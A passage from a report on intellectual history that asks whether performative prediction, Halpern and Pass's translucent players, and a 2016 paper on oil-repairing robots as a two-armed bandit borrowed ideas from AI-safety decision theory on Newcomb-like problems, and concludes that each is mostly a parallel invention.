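- A model θ* is performatively optimal if θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) on data from D(θ).

The first definition compares all models on the data that θ* produces, while the second compares each model on the data it produces itself. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, a stable model produces data that give no reason to replace it.

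Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a simple version of their example, a forecast of 50% gives the coin a 70% chance of heads, and each percentage point the forecast rises above 50% raises that chance by 0.2 points.

| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

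The stable forecast matches the coin's actual chance of heads. The optimal forecast is too high, but it makes heads more likely, and the resulting drop in uncertainty more than makes up for the exaggeration. A forecaster who starts at 70% and keeps updating to match the latest results would move to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%, never reaching the optimum.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. They also show that a stable model may not exist if the data respond abruptly. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least 0.5 and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 has the smallest squared error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*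 (2026) notes that such jumps are common when decision-makers act only on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

The stable model is sometimes close to the optimal one, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that it can be arbitrarily worse. In one example, methods for finding a stable model produce the model with the largest error.

A stable model closely resembles a ratifiable policy, which Bell and colleagues define as one that uses only the best actions given that the environment predicts that policy. In Newcomb's problem, if the model is the agent's probability of one-boxing, always two-boxing is both stable and ratifiable, while always one-boxing is optimal. Both theories use continuity to guarantee that a stable model or ratifiable policy exists.

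Performative prediction does not depend on which decision theory is right. Perdomo and colleagues treat D(θ) as the causal effect of deploying a model, so a CDT agent choosing a model would also prefer the optimal one. Their framework covers an older problem in machine learning where people change their data to get a better decision. There, the optimal model is what economists call a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best choice for a player who moves first and expects others to respond.

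Performative prediction is a clear case of parallel invention. Perdomo and colleagues take the term "performative" from social science, citing a 2007 book on how economists influence markets. Their references include nothing on Newcomb's problem or AI-safety decision theory, and their paper came out more than a year before Bell and colleagues published theirs. Given the existing work on strategic data and repeated retraining, someone would probably have developed the theory anyway. A draft from before February 2020 that took the idea of stability from AI-safety research would change this conclusion. A reference to ratifiability would not be enough, because that idea came from philosophers.

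### Players who think others will notice

Most game theory assumes that a player can change plans without affecting what the others do. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption. In its example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. A firm gains *r* by suing and loses *p* if the other sues, where *p* is larger than *r*, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak.

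Suppose a firm believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too. Suing gains the firm *r*, but the other firm's lawsuit would cost it *p*, so it cooperates if the expected loss *p*ε is greater than *r*. If suing is worth $1 million and the other firm's lawsuit would cost $10 million, a leak probability above 10% is enough. With the payoffs in this report, the probability has to be above 50%. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore benefit from spying on each other.

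Halpern and Pass's general theory gives each player beliefs about what the others would do if that player changed strategy. A player is rational if no change looks better given those beliefs. To find out what rational players might do, they repeatedly remove any strategy whose best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst possible payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can earn as much as 1 and defection as little as 0, so cooperation stays. Defection also stays, because it can earn as much as 2 and cooperation as little as −1. The theory therefore allows cooperation but does not predict it.

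Mistaken beliefs can also keep players cooperating, because a firm that never plans to sue never finds out whether such a plan would have leaked. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses the same approach to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas, even though they should not according to the standard theory.

The mathematics could represent a twin who would defect if the player did, but it takes the connection between the players' choices as given, much as Yudkowsky and Soares assume a correct map of what depends on an agent's decision function. Halpern and Pass's examples involve ordinary causes, such as a leak or a guilty expression, so a CDT agent with the same beliefs would also cooperate.

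Halpern and Pass's survey of earlier work discusses Nigel Howard's metagames, Tennenholtz's program equilibria and the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues. They note that program equilibrium requires players to know each other's programs, whereas translucent players only need to suspect that others might find out their plans. They consider perhaps the closest work to their own to be a 2003 paper by Spohn, in which a player's expectations about others can depend on the player's own action. AI-safety researchers also list Spohn as a forerunner, so the resemblance may partly come from a shared source.

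Translucent players are also a parallel invention. Dai's post on updateless decision theory was four years old by 2013, so it could have influenced Halpern and Pass, but they reached their theory by relaxing an assumption of game theory and reused no construction from the forums. Neither worked on the AI-safety programme, and their funding came from American science and defence agencies and a private foundation. If they had cited Dai's post as a source for the players' beliefs about changing strategy, this would be a mixed case.

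### Deep-sea robots and a two-armed bandit

The LessWrong post *newcomblike problems are the norm* also discusses information that leaks through facial expressions, and argues that people face Newcomb-like problems whenever others learn something about how they will choose. In one example, a candidate who will be timid in a job interview looks shy beforehand and does not get the job, while one who will be bold looks confident and gets it. Once the interview has begun, CDT favours timidity, because a confident-looking candidate gets the job either way and a shy-looking one will only be laughed at for being bold.

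Meyer and colleagues introduce Newcomb-like problems in words very similar to the post's. Both texts say these problems arise when others know about an agent's decision process through some mechanism not under "its direct control". Both then claim that most real decisions involving other people are Newcomb-like, and both mention "unconscious or unintentional signals". The paper does not cite the post. Its ten references include Nozick on Newcomb's problem and Lewis on that problem's connection to the prisoner's dilemma, but no AI-safety work.

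The experiment is much simpler than this introduction suggests. Two underwater robots find two leaking oil wells and cannot communicate. If both make repairs, each loses 2,000. If neither does, each loses 3,000. If only one does, that robot loses 4,000 and the other loses 1,000. Adding 3,000 to each payoff and dividing by 1,000 gives the prisoner's dilemma used in this report.

Meyer and colleagues calculate the expected payoffs as follows:

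- Repair: −2,000*p* − 4,000(1 − *p*)
- No repair: −3,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)

Repairing is better if *p* is above 0.75, the same threshold as for cooperating with an imperfect twin. They describe *p* as the probability that the other robot will make repairs, but the formulas only make sense if *p* is the probability that it will make the same choice. If *p* were the probability that the other robot repairs, not repairing would be 1,000 better for any value of *p*.

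They also consider a human in a small submarine, who would lose 1,000,000 by repairing alone. The robot's threshold stays at 0.75, but the human should attempt a repair only if *p* is above 0.999.

The learning experiment is set up as a two-armed bandit problem, like a choice between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The learner has two actions and no other information, so it only has to discover which action costs less on average. When *p* is 0.9, for example, repairing costs 2,200 on average and not repairing costs 2,800. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner learned to repair when *p* was high and not to repair when it was low. Near 0.75, it chose more or less at random.

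This avoids the question that divides decision theorists, because the learner never has to consider why its action and the prediction match. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, robots learned not to repair when each received only its own payoff. They learned to repair when each received the total payoff, which changed what they valued rather than how they decided.

The 2016 paper borrows vocabulary, and apparently some wording, from AI-safety decision theory. Its learning algorithms come from standard reinforcement learning, and its results would be the same without the borrowed sentences. The claim of borrowing assumes that the post came first, which is plausible because the post belongs to a longer series on the same subject. If the post came later, the borrowing went the other way. The paper would count as a direct descendant only if it had also taken its bandit model from AI-safety work.
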